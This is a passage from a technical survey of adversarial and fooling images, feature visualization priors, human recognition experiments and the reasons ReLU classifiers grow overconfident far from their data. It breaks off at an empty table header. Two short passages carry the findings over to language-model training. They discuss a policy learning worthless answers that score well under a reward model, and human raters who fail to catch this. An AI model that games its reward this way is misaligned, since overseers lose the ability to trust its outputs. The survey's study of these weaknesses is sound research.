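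The other main ingredient is to optimize the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. Let $X_k$ be the strength of a wave with frequency $k$, and let the optimizer adjust a variable $z_k$, with $X_k = z_k / k$. Equal values of $z$ then give an image with roughly the spectrum of a photograph. By the chain rule, the gradient for $z_k$ is $1/k$ times the gradient for $X_k$, and any change in $z_k$ moves $X_k$ by only $1/k$ as much. One step of plain gradient ascent therefore changes the image by

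$$\Delta X_k = \frac{\eta}{k^2} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_k}$$

For the same gradient, a wave with $k = 100$ grows 10,000 times more slowly than one with $k = 1$. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, evens out step sizes, so the ratio is closer to 100. The pictures were much better and formed sooner.

This change of variables keeps every image reachable and does not move the maxima, but it steers the search towards different ones. It is unclear whether the search would eventually reach the same noise. The activation keeps rising for as long as the search runs, so the readable picture may only be an intermediate stage. However, the change of variables seems to reduce the high frequencies even with all the other constraints turned off.

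Fel and colleagues introduced a stricter constraint in 2023 with Magnitude Constrained Optimization, or MACO. Each of the waves that make up an image has a strength, called its magnitude, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, MACO holds the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and optimizes only the phases. It therefore cannot produce an image that consists mainly of fine checkerboards, which would need far more power at the highest frequencies than the fixed magnitudes allow.

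Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking pictures out of frozen CLIP encoders with no trained generator at all. They build the image from layers of different resolutions:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Bigl(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Bigr)$$

The component $P_1$ is a single pixel stretched over the whole picture, $P_{224}$ has full resolution, and the others lie in between. The $\tanh$ function keeps the result within the valid pixel range. Gradient ascent adjusts all the components at once to bring the image's vector closer to the vector of a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". A change to $P_1$ moves all 50,176 pixels together, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Broad changes that help everywhere add up, while patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel cancel. The search takes only 100 steps, each averaging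 over 32 randomly shifted copies of the image with added noise.

Fort and Whitaker compared three versions of the search. Optimizing pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding the random changes and averaging over three CLIP models gave some structure but no coherent scene, and adding the resolution layers gave a natural picture. The spectrum of a generated image also followed the $1/f^2$ law. The comparison relies on sample pictures instead of a measured success rate, but the difference is clear. The full-resolution component can represent any image on its own, so the method could still produce any of the noise patterns. CLIP matches both natural scenes and noise to a caption, and the search determines which kind of image is found.

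Even then, the optimizer could score well by writing the prompt into the image as text, because CLIP also responds to written words. Fort and Whitaker had to subtract the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to prevent this. A picture of the word "volcano" is readable but doesn't show a volcano, so a constraint that prevents noise doesn't rule out every way to score well without the intended content. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same layered search to avoid patterns that exploit one model's quirks and transfer poorly to others.

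### Borrowing from real images

A prior can also come from data. In 2016 Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski, Brox and Clune trained a generator, a network $G$ that turns a short code $z$ into an image, and then searched over codes instead of pixels:

$$\max_z \; f_c(G(z))$$

Both networks stay frozen during the search. Vitalab's *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2018) describes how the generator learns to rebuild a photograph from a vector of features produced by a fixed encoder. The generator is trained to match the photograph's pixels, to match its features in another fixed network, and to produce images that a discriminator, a network trained to spot generated images, cannot tell from real ones.

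The results looked almost like photographs, but a generator trained to rebuild photographs tends to draw plausible objects whatever network is guiding it. *Feature Visualization* raised this concern about learned priors in 2017, and noted that a very strong prior makes the optimization resemble a search through the dataset, which defeats much of the purpose.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, share that concern and avoid a generator, but they use photographs differently. They make the activations inside the network resemble those that real images produce, rather than driving an activation as high as possible. To picture a class, they run a random selection of its photographs through the network and record the activations in each channel (the outputs of one filter). They then sort these values and the generated image's values separately, pair them by rank, and penalize the squared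 differences.

Suppose a channel has the values 9, 1 and 2 for the generated image and 4, 3 and 0 for the photographs. The pairs are 9 with 4, 2 with 3, and 1 with 0, so the loss is $(25 + 1 + 1)/3 = 9$. Most of the loss comes from the 9, which is too high, whereas activation maximization would push that value higher still. The loss also penalizes the repetition that is common in optimized images, because a dozen pairs of fox ears would give far more high values in an ear channel than any photograph of a fox does.

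Görgün and colleagues classified each image with the network that had guided the search and with a separate CLIP model, using the ImageNet class list as CLIP's options. The table gives the share of images that each network assigned to the intended class. The Fourier row shows the 2017 approach, and DeepInversion is an earlier method that maximizes a class score while matching some feature statistics.

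| Method | ResNet50, by its own label | ResNet50, by CLIP's label | ViT-L-16, by its own label | ViT-L-16, by CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | not applicable | not applicable |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |
| Real photographs | not reported | 69.1% | not reported | 64.8% |

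Oddly, the network used to optimize an image for a class usually gives that image another label. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the image. Maximizing a logit does not keep these features out, because the other logits can rise too. When Nguyen and colleagues used gradient ascent to maximize confidence rather than a logit, confidence reached 99.99%.

ResNet50 assigns DeepInversion's images to the intended class every time, but CLIP does so less than a third of the time. A high score from the network the images were optimized against is therefore almost no evidence that they show the object. A network not used in the optimization gives better evidence, but it can also be wrong. For example, CLIP recognized VITAL's images for ViT-L-16 slightly more often than real photographs.

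In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of VITAL images were closer to the true class than their descriptions of images from other methods, with a median textual similarity more than 0.2 higher. VITAL therefore does produce more understandable images, but they show which features a network detects in real photographs of a class. They cannot show what the network would score highest, so a clear VITAL image of a starfish is no evidence that the same network would reject a fooling image.

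### Training a different classifier

All of these methods leave the classifier alone and restrain the search. The alternative is to train a classifier on which a nearly unrestrained search gives recognizable objects. Adversarial training does this by minimizing the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Bigl( \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Bigr)$$

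At each step, the program first looks for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, then updates the weights $\theta$ to classify the changed image correctly.

A two-class classifier with a linear score $w \cdot x$ shows why adversarial training affects visualization. The worst change of length $\varepsilon$ points directly against the weights and lowers the score for the right class by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so adversarial training penalizes large weights. A faint pattern that reliably separates the two classes is useful in ordinary training, but it needs large weights to affect the score, and in adversarial training the penalty on those weights can exceed the benefit. The classifier then relies on features that only a large, usually visible, change can alter. Deep networks are not linear, but adversarial training also penalizes their reliance on faint patterns.

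Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated images with an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they drew a random starting image from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of that class's photographs, which gave a coloured blur. They then followed the gradient towards the class, pulling the image back whenever it moved more than a set distance from the start. They used no smoothness penalty, random transformations or generator, and their published samples, which were randomly selected, show recognizable objects.

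They also scored the pictures with two standard measures. The Inception Score is high when a fixed classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary across images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. BigGAN was then the leading image generator.

| Images | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 |
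|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier | 259.0 | 36.0 | 7.5 |
| BigGAN | 233.1 | 7.4 | 9.22 |
| Real training images | 331.9 | not reported | 11.2 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's images beat BigGAN's on the Inception Score but did much worse on the other measure. Santurkar and colleagues attribute this to their images still being essentially adversarial examples. Such images often transfer to other networks, including the one that computes the Inception Score, which then labels them more confidently than their realism warrants. An image can therefore be recognizable and still inflate the score from a frozen network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the method did not beat BigGAN even on the Inception Score.

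This robust classifier classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, fewer than the AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled in 2014. High accuracy therefore does not explain why a network's gradients lead to recognizable objects. Adversarial training also does not guarantee that a network learns the intended object. When Santurkar and colleagues trained some robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, the task was so easy that the networks relied on the background, and optimizing an image towards "zebra" did not produce a meaningful translation.

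The effect extends to units inside the network. Santurkar and colleagues credit Engstrom and colleagues, also in 2019, with observing that raising a single internal activation of a robust model changes the image in a consistent and meaningful way, such as by adding stripes. Santurkar and colleagues used this to build a painting tool that maximizes one activation within a chosen region and penalizes changes elsewhere. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) later used the gradients of a robust classifier to guide a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise.

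### When readable pictures mislead

Geirhos and colleagues challenged feature visualization as a whole in 2023. According to *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025), they found that convolutional networks process synthetic images differently from natural ones. If an optimized image activates a unit through different processing than photographs do, it shows one way to activate the unit without explaining what the unit does in normal use. Even a clear image may therefore mislead. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that synthetic images explain little more than a selection of the photographs that most activate a unit.

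Measurements from other groups fit this objection. Görgün and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the activations in a network's last hidden layer for five breeds of dog. The photographs formed five clusters, while the images from the Fourier approach collapsed onto a single point away from every real photograph. Such maps distort distances, so the size of the gap means little, but the collapse suggests that the network represented the Fourier images of all five breeds in much the same way. DeepInversion's images did land in the right clusters, but people could hardly recognize a dog in them, so natural-looking activations don't guarantee a natural-looking picture.

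Accuracy on held-out photographs can also mislead, which is one reason to keep making visualizations. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on a network's internal activations to detect 148 concepts, such as "horse". For each concept, they then trained a second classifier using the first one's false positives as its positive examples, such as horse-free images that the first had classified as horses. On new photographs, the first classifiers were right 81% of the time and the second ones 74%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the apparent accuracy at detecting horses therefore came from detecting things that accompany horses. The researchers used feature visualization to look for such cases, much as the 2015 dumbbell pictures had revealed the arms.

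### Separating the prior from the classifier

The content of a recognizable picture can come from the constraint or from the network being visualized. The arms in the dumbbell images must have come from the classifier, because a rule that neighbouring pixels should be similar contains no information about arms. This reasoning fails with a learned generator, because its training images also included arms.

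Experiments can separate the effects of the network and the search by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Fort and Whitaker kept the encoders and changed the search, and the output went from noise to scenery, so the search caused the difference. They also found that some CLIP models worked much worse than others under the same procedure, for no obvious reason, so the encoder matters as well. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues reused one generator with different networks in 2016. It worked well for networks trained on new datasets but only somewhat well for new architectures, which would be surprising if the generator alone determined the images.

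Szokalski and Modrzejewski's work on Stable Diffusion shows both sources in one system. They visualize features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a layer's activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept, which individual channels of the layer often do not. The search runs for 100 steps over the generator's compressed representation of an image. It starts from an image generated by steering, which means artificially strengthening the feature while the model runs.

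In an early comparison, before the researchers had tuned the other constraints, they started from random noise instead of a picture, and all twelve channels and features they tried gave noise. The starting picture therefore made a large difference, at least at that stage of tuning, but it did not always supply the content. One feature gave coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right at every stage of image generation tested. The steered pictures for this feature showed no consistent diagonal, so the diagonal must have come from the optimization. Real images that activated the feature had little in common except a diagonal composition. For another feature, the search produced human figures at two stages, but at a third it returned plain pictures much like the starting one, from which a viewer could learn nothing about the feature.

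Szokalski and Modrzejewski also compared autoencoder features with raw channels of the same layer and found the raw channels much harder to interpret. This comparison is less controlled than the others because the two groups also had different penalties and steering strengths. High activation did not mean that an image was meaningful. The search drove one raw channel to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, and produced a mixture of fur, eyes and paws. Even the clearest result, for the diagonal feature, was far outside the normal range, with an activation of 10.6 when ordinary images reach at most 3 to 4.

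The same ambiguity can arise in language. A policy may write fluently because the KL penalty keeps it close to a fluent starting model, in which case its fluency is weak evidence about whether the reward model would have given gibberish a low score.

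## Experiments with human observers

Calling a picture a fooling image implies that people cannot recognize it. Nguyen and colleagues relied on their own viewing of the pictures to judge this, and their description is still in use. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues called such images "entirely unrecognizable". Other researchers have tested the claim by showing fooling images to hundreds of people. Their results differ widely, mainly because they chose different images and asked different questions.

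### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told volunteers that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures and asked them to guess each answer. Their eight experiments included 1,800 people recruited online. The first used 48 of the patterned CPPN images from the 2014 study. Each image appeared above two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the other 47 images. The researchers excluded people who rushed or quit. The remaining 185 picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, and as a group preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

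A random alternative is often easy to reject, though. Someone who sees an orange-yellow blob can choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" on colour alone. The second experiment therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the bagel, and participants still favoured the first choice for 71% of the images. Zhou and Firestone then displayed all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another answered the question "What is this?". In both groups, about nine in ten people agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

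Zhou and Firestone also tested eight of the images that look like television static. Participants saw a label such as "robin" with five photographs of robins, and chose the static image that best matched the label. They matched each image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone point out that a very close look at the static may reveal a small object, often near the centre.

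### How much agreement there was

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to measuring agreement with AlexNet by how many people beat chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser matches AlexNet once on average, so two matches are enough to count as agreement. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label experiments matched AlexNet on at least half of the images.

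Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed. They also ran new experiments with about 200 people each. In one, they took ten of the 48 images and offered the network's label and three alternatives for each. One group got random alternatives, and the other got alternatives that the researchers had picked for their resemblance to the image. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labels "volcano", the researchers picked "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

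The table combines the two sets of experiments. Its last column estimates the fraction $k$ of images that people recognize, assuming they guess blindly on the rest. Under that assumption, their agreement is $a = k + (1 - k)c$, where $c$ is the chance rate, so $k = (a - c)/(1 - c)$.

| Task | Agreement | Chance | Implied $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labels, random alternative | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
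| Two labels, network's first and second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Match a label to one of eight static images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Four labels, random alternatives | 49.8% | 25% | 33% |
| Four labels, similar-looking alternatives | 28.5% | 25% | 5% |

If people recognized the objects, $k$ would stay about the same when only the labels changed. Instead, it falls from 48% to 8% for the same 48 images, and from 33% to 5% for the same ten. Participants were evidently using colours and shapes to rule out labels, which works only when the other labels don't fit them too.

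AlexNet had the same similar-looking labels among its 1,000 options and still gave its own choice more than 99% confidence, which weakens the objection that these labels were chosen to make people fail. People would also probably not choose "table lamp" over "volcano" for an ordinary photograph of a volcano.

Agreement also varied widely between images. The "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, but on 21 of the 48 images agreement was at or below chance. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of five images from a class looked most and least like it. Other participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images chosen as most like their class and below chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

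Participants did no better than chance on the static that had fooled a digit classifier. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static by gradient ascent from random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified it with more than 99% confidence. They showed 200 people three of these images at a time and asked which one contained a given object. Agreement with the networks' labels was at chance overall, and no individual image was above chance. Calling fooling images "unrecognizable" is therefore accurate for this static, but too strong for many of the patterned images.

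### Picking a label and naming an object

None of these tasks required people to name the object without a list of options. Zhou and Firestone concede that people would be unlikely to identify the target classes without some idea of the options, but a classifier also chooses from a fixed set of labels. They compare its answer to saying that a cloud looks like a dog, rather than that it is one.

They also suggest that a softmax over the participants' votes could turn a modest preference into high confidence, as it does with a network's logits. This could work for the static images, since participants most often chose the network's label for six of the eight. But with all 48 labels on display, participants' most common answer differed from AlexNet's for about three-quarters of the patterned images, so a softmax would only have made the group more confident in a different label.

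Another of Dujmović and colleagues' experiments came closest to free naming, in a preliminary step. They selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence, and asked 20 people to suggest three labels of their own for each. They used these suggestions to choose the alternatives for a four-label test, in which a new group picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. This is partly because the researchers had first removed any images that really looked like the class. Still, it shows that nearly all of ten networks can agree on a label that people don't favour.

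### Images that a network cannot tell from photographs

A fooling search usually pushes a score as high as it will go. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, asked only that a network respond to an artificial image as it does to a real one. They took a photograph $x_0$, recorded the activations $A(x_0)$ in one layer of a frozen network, and started from noise to minimize

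$$\frac{\lVert A(x) - A(x_0) \rVert}{\lVert A(x_0) \rVert}$$

The result is a model metamer. The later layers compute their activations from those of the matched layer, so they process the metamer almost exactly like the photograph, and the network gives both the same label. A detector for abnormally high activations in those layers would not flag the metamer.

Feather and colleagues tested metamers from ten standard vision networks on groups of about 20 people. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose among 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25%. In an earlier laboratory test of the same task, people had classified 89% of natural images correctly. Metamers that matched an early layer looked much like the original photograph, but people recognized fewer of those that matched deeper layers, and their accuracy was close to chance for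 the last layers. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did speech networks, for which listeners picked the spoken word from a list of 793.

A smoothness penalty of the kind used in feature visualization made metamers somewhat easier to recognize. Training the network adversarially helped more, but late-layer metamers remained harder to recognize than natural images in every network tested. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognizable metamers.

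People tended to recognize a network's metamers when other networks also recognized them, which suggests that much of the mismatch with human perception is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by generating metamers that match several networks at once. With convolutional networks, this can produce recognizable metamers even for late layers. Groups of adversarially trained transformers, however, produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognizability.

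### Changes that also shift human judgments

Images altered to fool classifiers can also influence people's judgments. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues showed people altered photographs for about 70 milliseconds. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the alterations lowered accuracy by less than 10%. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues asked people which of two nearly identical images looked more like a given class, and found a bias in their answers even with unlimited viewing time.

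Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used gradients from a frozen ResNet-50 to alter photographs of animals, keeping the total change within a set distance in pixel space. Participants, 119 in all, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab.

The largest changes in the main comparison had a length of 30, while two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image's 150,528 values, moves each value by about 8% of its range, or 20 of the usual 255 brightness steps. Such a change is often visible, but random changes of this size do not stop people from recognizing the object.

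Changes computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people either. When Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of responses no longer named the original animal. They could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance, which participants picked 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had no such effect. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted people's answers.

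Whether these responses are mistakes depends on the definition. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image. By that standard, answering "cat" to a dog photograph with added cat features is an error. But the altered picture could also be said to partly show a cat, which would make the answer reasonable. The forced choice doesn't distinguish between these readings, because people couldn't answer "a dog with something odd about its face". When the search started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although for some classes the images often didn't look convincing.

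### Robust networks against human consensus

Some image changes affect both people and a robust network, but the two can still draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for such differences by comparing four adversarially trained classifiers in pairs. They used a frozen image generator to search for pictures that one classifier labelled as, say, a lion and the other as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 of these pictures, with no time limit.

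Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it. Exactly one of the two classifiers matches any given answer, so the average over all four must be about 50% whatever people choose. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier consistently matched people's answers, but none did. People mostly agreed with each other, and the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

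Seventeen other robust classifiers offer a fairer comparison because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust classifiers did not agree with participants noticeably more often.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), Tausani, Muratore and colleagues tested 25 participants on images from 12 categories. People classified the images that most strongly activated a robust network's class outputs about as accurately as natural photographs. The researchers then searched for images that kept a class output nearly as active while changing the network's internal representation as much as possible. The deeper the layer where they made this change, the less recognizable the robust network's images became. The image that most activates a class output can therefore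 look right to people even though the network also responds strongly to images they find much harder to identify.

Brief exposure doesn't explain why people and networks make different errors. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* compares people with ten networks and finds that shorter viewing times do not make human errors more like the networks'.

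### What a human rater would catch

Whether a person would notice that a policy had learned to produce worthless answers that score well is an empirical question, though developers sometimes assume the answer is yes. It depends on what the person is asked. Comparisons collected for a reward model are also forced choices. A rater who has to pick between two bad responses still produces a preference, and the record doesn't show that neither was acceptable. A rater who sees a response with its high score, and has to say whether the score makes sense, is in much the same position as someone who is told that the orange curve is a volcano. Asking what the response says, or whether it is correct, before revealing the score would be a harder test.

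Human raters may also share some of the reward model's errors. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, image changes that fooled a network trained to be more robust also misled people, while people ignored the changes that fooled the ordinary network. If text behaves similarly, a reward model that matches its raters' judgments more closely would give high scores to obvious nonsense less often, but more of its remaining mistakes would be ones the raters also make. Those mistakes would be harder to find by asking the same raters again. Experiments on pictures and sounds cannot establish how often this happens with written answers, which people can reread and check against other sources.

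## Why classifiers are confident far from their data

The static that fooled AlexNet contained nothing people could recognize, so the network's near certainty must come from how it computes its scores. One explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which argues that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. When a linear function has very many inputs, small changes to each can add up to a large change in its output.

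### Many small changes that add up

Take a linear classifier with two classes. The gap between its logits is $w \cdot x + b$, where $w_i$ is the difference between the weights that the two classes put on input $i$. Suppose that nobody may change any input by more than $\varepsilon$. The best strategy is to move every input by exactly $\varepsilon$, up where $w_i$ is positive and down where it is negative. The gap then grows by

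$$\sum_i \varepsilon \lvert w_i \rvert = \varepsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose $m$ is 0.01 and each input moves by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of 255 brightness steps. A single input then changes the gap by only 0.0005, but if all the shifts push the gap the same way, together they change it by about 75. A gap of 3 is enough for 95% confidence. If the shifts have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.2. This is why random noise may have little effect on a classifier that an optimized pattern of the same strength fools completely.

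Deep networks are nonlinear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. In one test, they altered images of handwritten digits with a single step of this kind, following the sign of the gradient. A network with an error rate of about 1% on clean digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

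Linearity makes a classifier easy to fool only if its weights also point in a direction that means nothing to people. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) constructs two classes of artificial images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Pushing an image along the weights turns it into a real member of the other class, so the classifier is correct when it changes the label.

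*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly by measuring where a network switches from one linear piece to another. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the network switched significantly more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results rule out the literal claim that a network is a single linear function around each input. They are consistent with the weaker claim that small contributions can add up across many pieces if the slopes mostly agree. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the logits for one digit against the size of the adversarial step, the lines had kinks, but the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range of step sizes.

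### Noise without any search

In a linear model, the gap between class scores grows with distance, so a point far from the data in almost any direction should get a confident label. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on what they call rubbish class examples, inputs that belong to none of the classes. They drew every pixel independently from a standard Gaussian distribution and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

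| Classifier | Trained on | Noise images assigned to a class | Average confidence in those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, softmax output | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network, separate output per class | MNIST | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear classifier with softmax | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The network with separate outputs could have rejected all ten digits but still accepted most of the noise, so softmax's inability to reject every class explains only part of the problem. The linear classifier also accepted noise despite having no hidden layers, so depth is not the cause either. An RBF (radial basis function) network, which scores an input by its distance from particular points, accepted none of the noise.

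The labels were very unevenly distributed. Of the noise images that fooled the maxout network on MNIST, 45.3% were classified as 5s and none as 8s. On CIFAR-10, about half were classified as frogs and none as airplanes. Finding noise that a network classifies with high confidence is therefore easier than finding noise that it assigns to a chosen class. But one gradient step towards the chosen class was usually enough to produce that label. On CIFAR-10, this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average across the ten classes, and in 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class.

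Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that thousands of generations of evolution were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the patterns in the CPPN images came from the encoding. The dotted canvases that later fooled ImageNet classifiers support the second conclusion. A weakness of the noise test is that about two-thirds of the values in a standard Gaussian sample fall outside 0 to 1, so on MNIST most of the pixels were darker than black or brighter than white.

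### A theorem about rays

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the intuition about distance into a theorem about networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it outputs zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network's logits are an affine function of its input, $f(x) = Vx + a$, for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The combinations of active units divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The same holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual connections, and max or average pooling.

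The theorem has one condition, which is that within any region no two rows of $V$ are identical. In other words, no two classes respond to the input in exactly the same way. Then for almost every input $x$,

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \; \max_k \; p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

"Almost every" means the exceptions have zero volume. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates the condition, and even then the result would still apply outside the region where the violation occurs.

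The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually reaches one that it never leaves. In that last region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha \, (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Because the rows differ, ties occur only on a set without volume. The first term therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$ while the second stays fixed, every gap in favour of $k$ becomes as large as one likes, and softmax turns such gaps into a probability close to one.

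Suppose there are two classes, the constants cancel, and $x$ already lies in the last region with a logit gap of 2. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. Multiplying the input by 5 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995, although the network has learned nothing about inputs that far out. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases the scaling needed to reach the same confidence. If the logits are divided by 10, the input has to be multiplied by 50 instead of 5.

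Real images cannot be scaled up without limit, because pixel values have a maximum. An image whose brightest value is half the maximum can only be doubled before it leaves the valid range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. It also cannot by itself explain the fooling images of 2014, which all had valid pixel values.

An experiment tested whether scaling up an image also produces high confidence when pixel values must stay in the valid range. It multiplied each of 10,000 images of uniform random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence, then clipped every value back into the range from 0 to 1. The median factor was 1.5 on MNIST and between 8 and 28 on three datasets of small colour images. Depending on the dataset, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images still got more than 95% confidence. With a factor of 8,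 clipping sets almost nine values in ten to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with scattered darker specks. A clipped image is no longer a scaled copy of the original, so the theorem does not predict this result, but the experiment shows how to make valid fooling images with very little computation.

Some kinds of classifier become less confident far from their data. Hein and colleagues also proved that an RBF network's confidence approaches $1/K$ for each of $K$ classes as the input moves away from all the training points. Its logits are weighted sums of terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2}$, one for each training point $x_i$, and all of these terms approach zero far from the training points. But RBF networks generalize poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues' RBF network had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary test digits. They also tried deeper networks of similar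 kinds, but every model that resisted adversarial changes had a high error on its training set.

### Unfamiliar inputs and optimized inputs

Most unfamiliar inputs are not optimized, and there is evidence that classifiers often become less confident on these. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data, such as sketches instead of photographs, or product reviews by different customers. The less the inputs resembled the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant. This constant was roughly the prediction that would keep the training loss low if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that prediction is the frequency of each class in the training set, so confidence fell.

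Their explanation is that the later layers respond strongly only to a narrow set of directions, which training inputs tend to follow. An unfamiliar input mostly misses these directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's stored constants determine the output. This is consistent with the ReLU theorem, because a blurred photograph is a valid image at an ordinary distance from the origin, while the theorem describes the limit as that distance grows.

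Kang and colleagues also report where the pattern fails. When they altered MNIST digits with Goodfellow's gradient step, the signal grew through the layers instead of shrinking, and the predictions moved away from the constant. They suggest that optimization aligns the input with the network's weights, as in the linear argument. The pattern also failed without optimization in a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its estimates rose as the researchers added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

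Hein and colleagues measured how much gradient ascent adds to a network's confidence on noise. They gave normally trained networks smoothed random noise, then used gradient ascent to change each value by up to 0.3 to maximize the confidence. The table gives the average confidence in the top class. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small pictures in 100 classes.

| Trained on | Real test images | Smoothed noise | Noise after optimization |
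|---|---|---|---|
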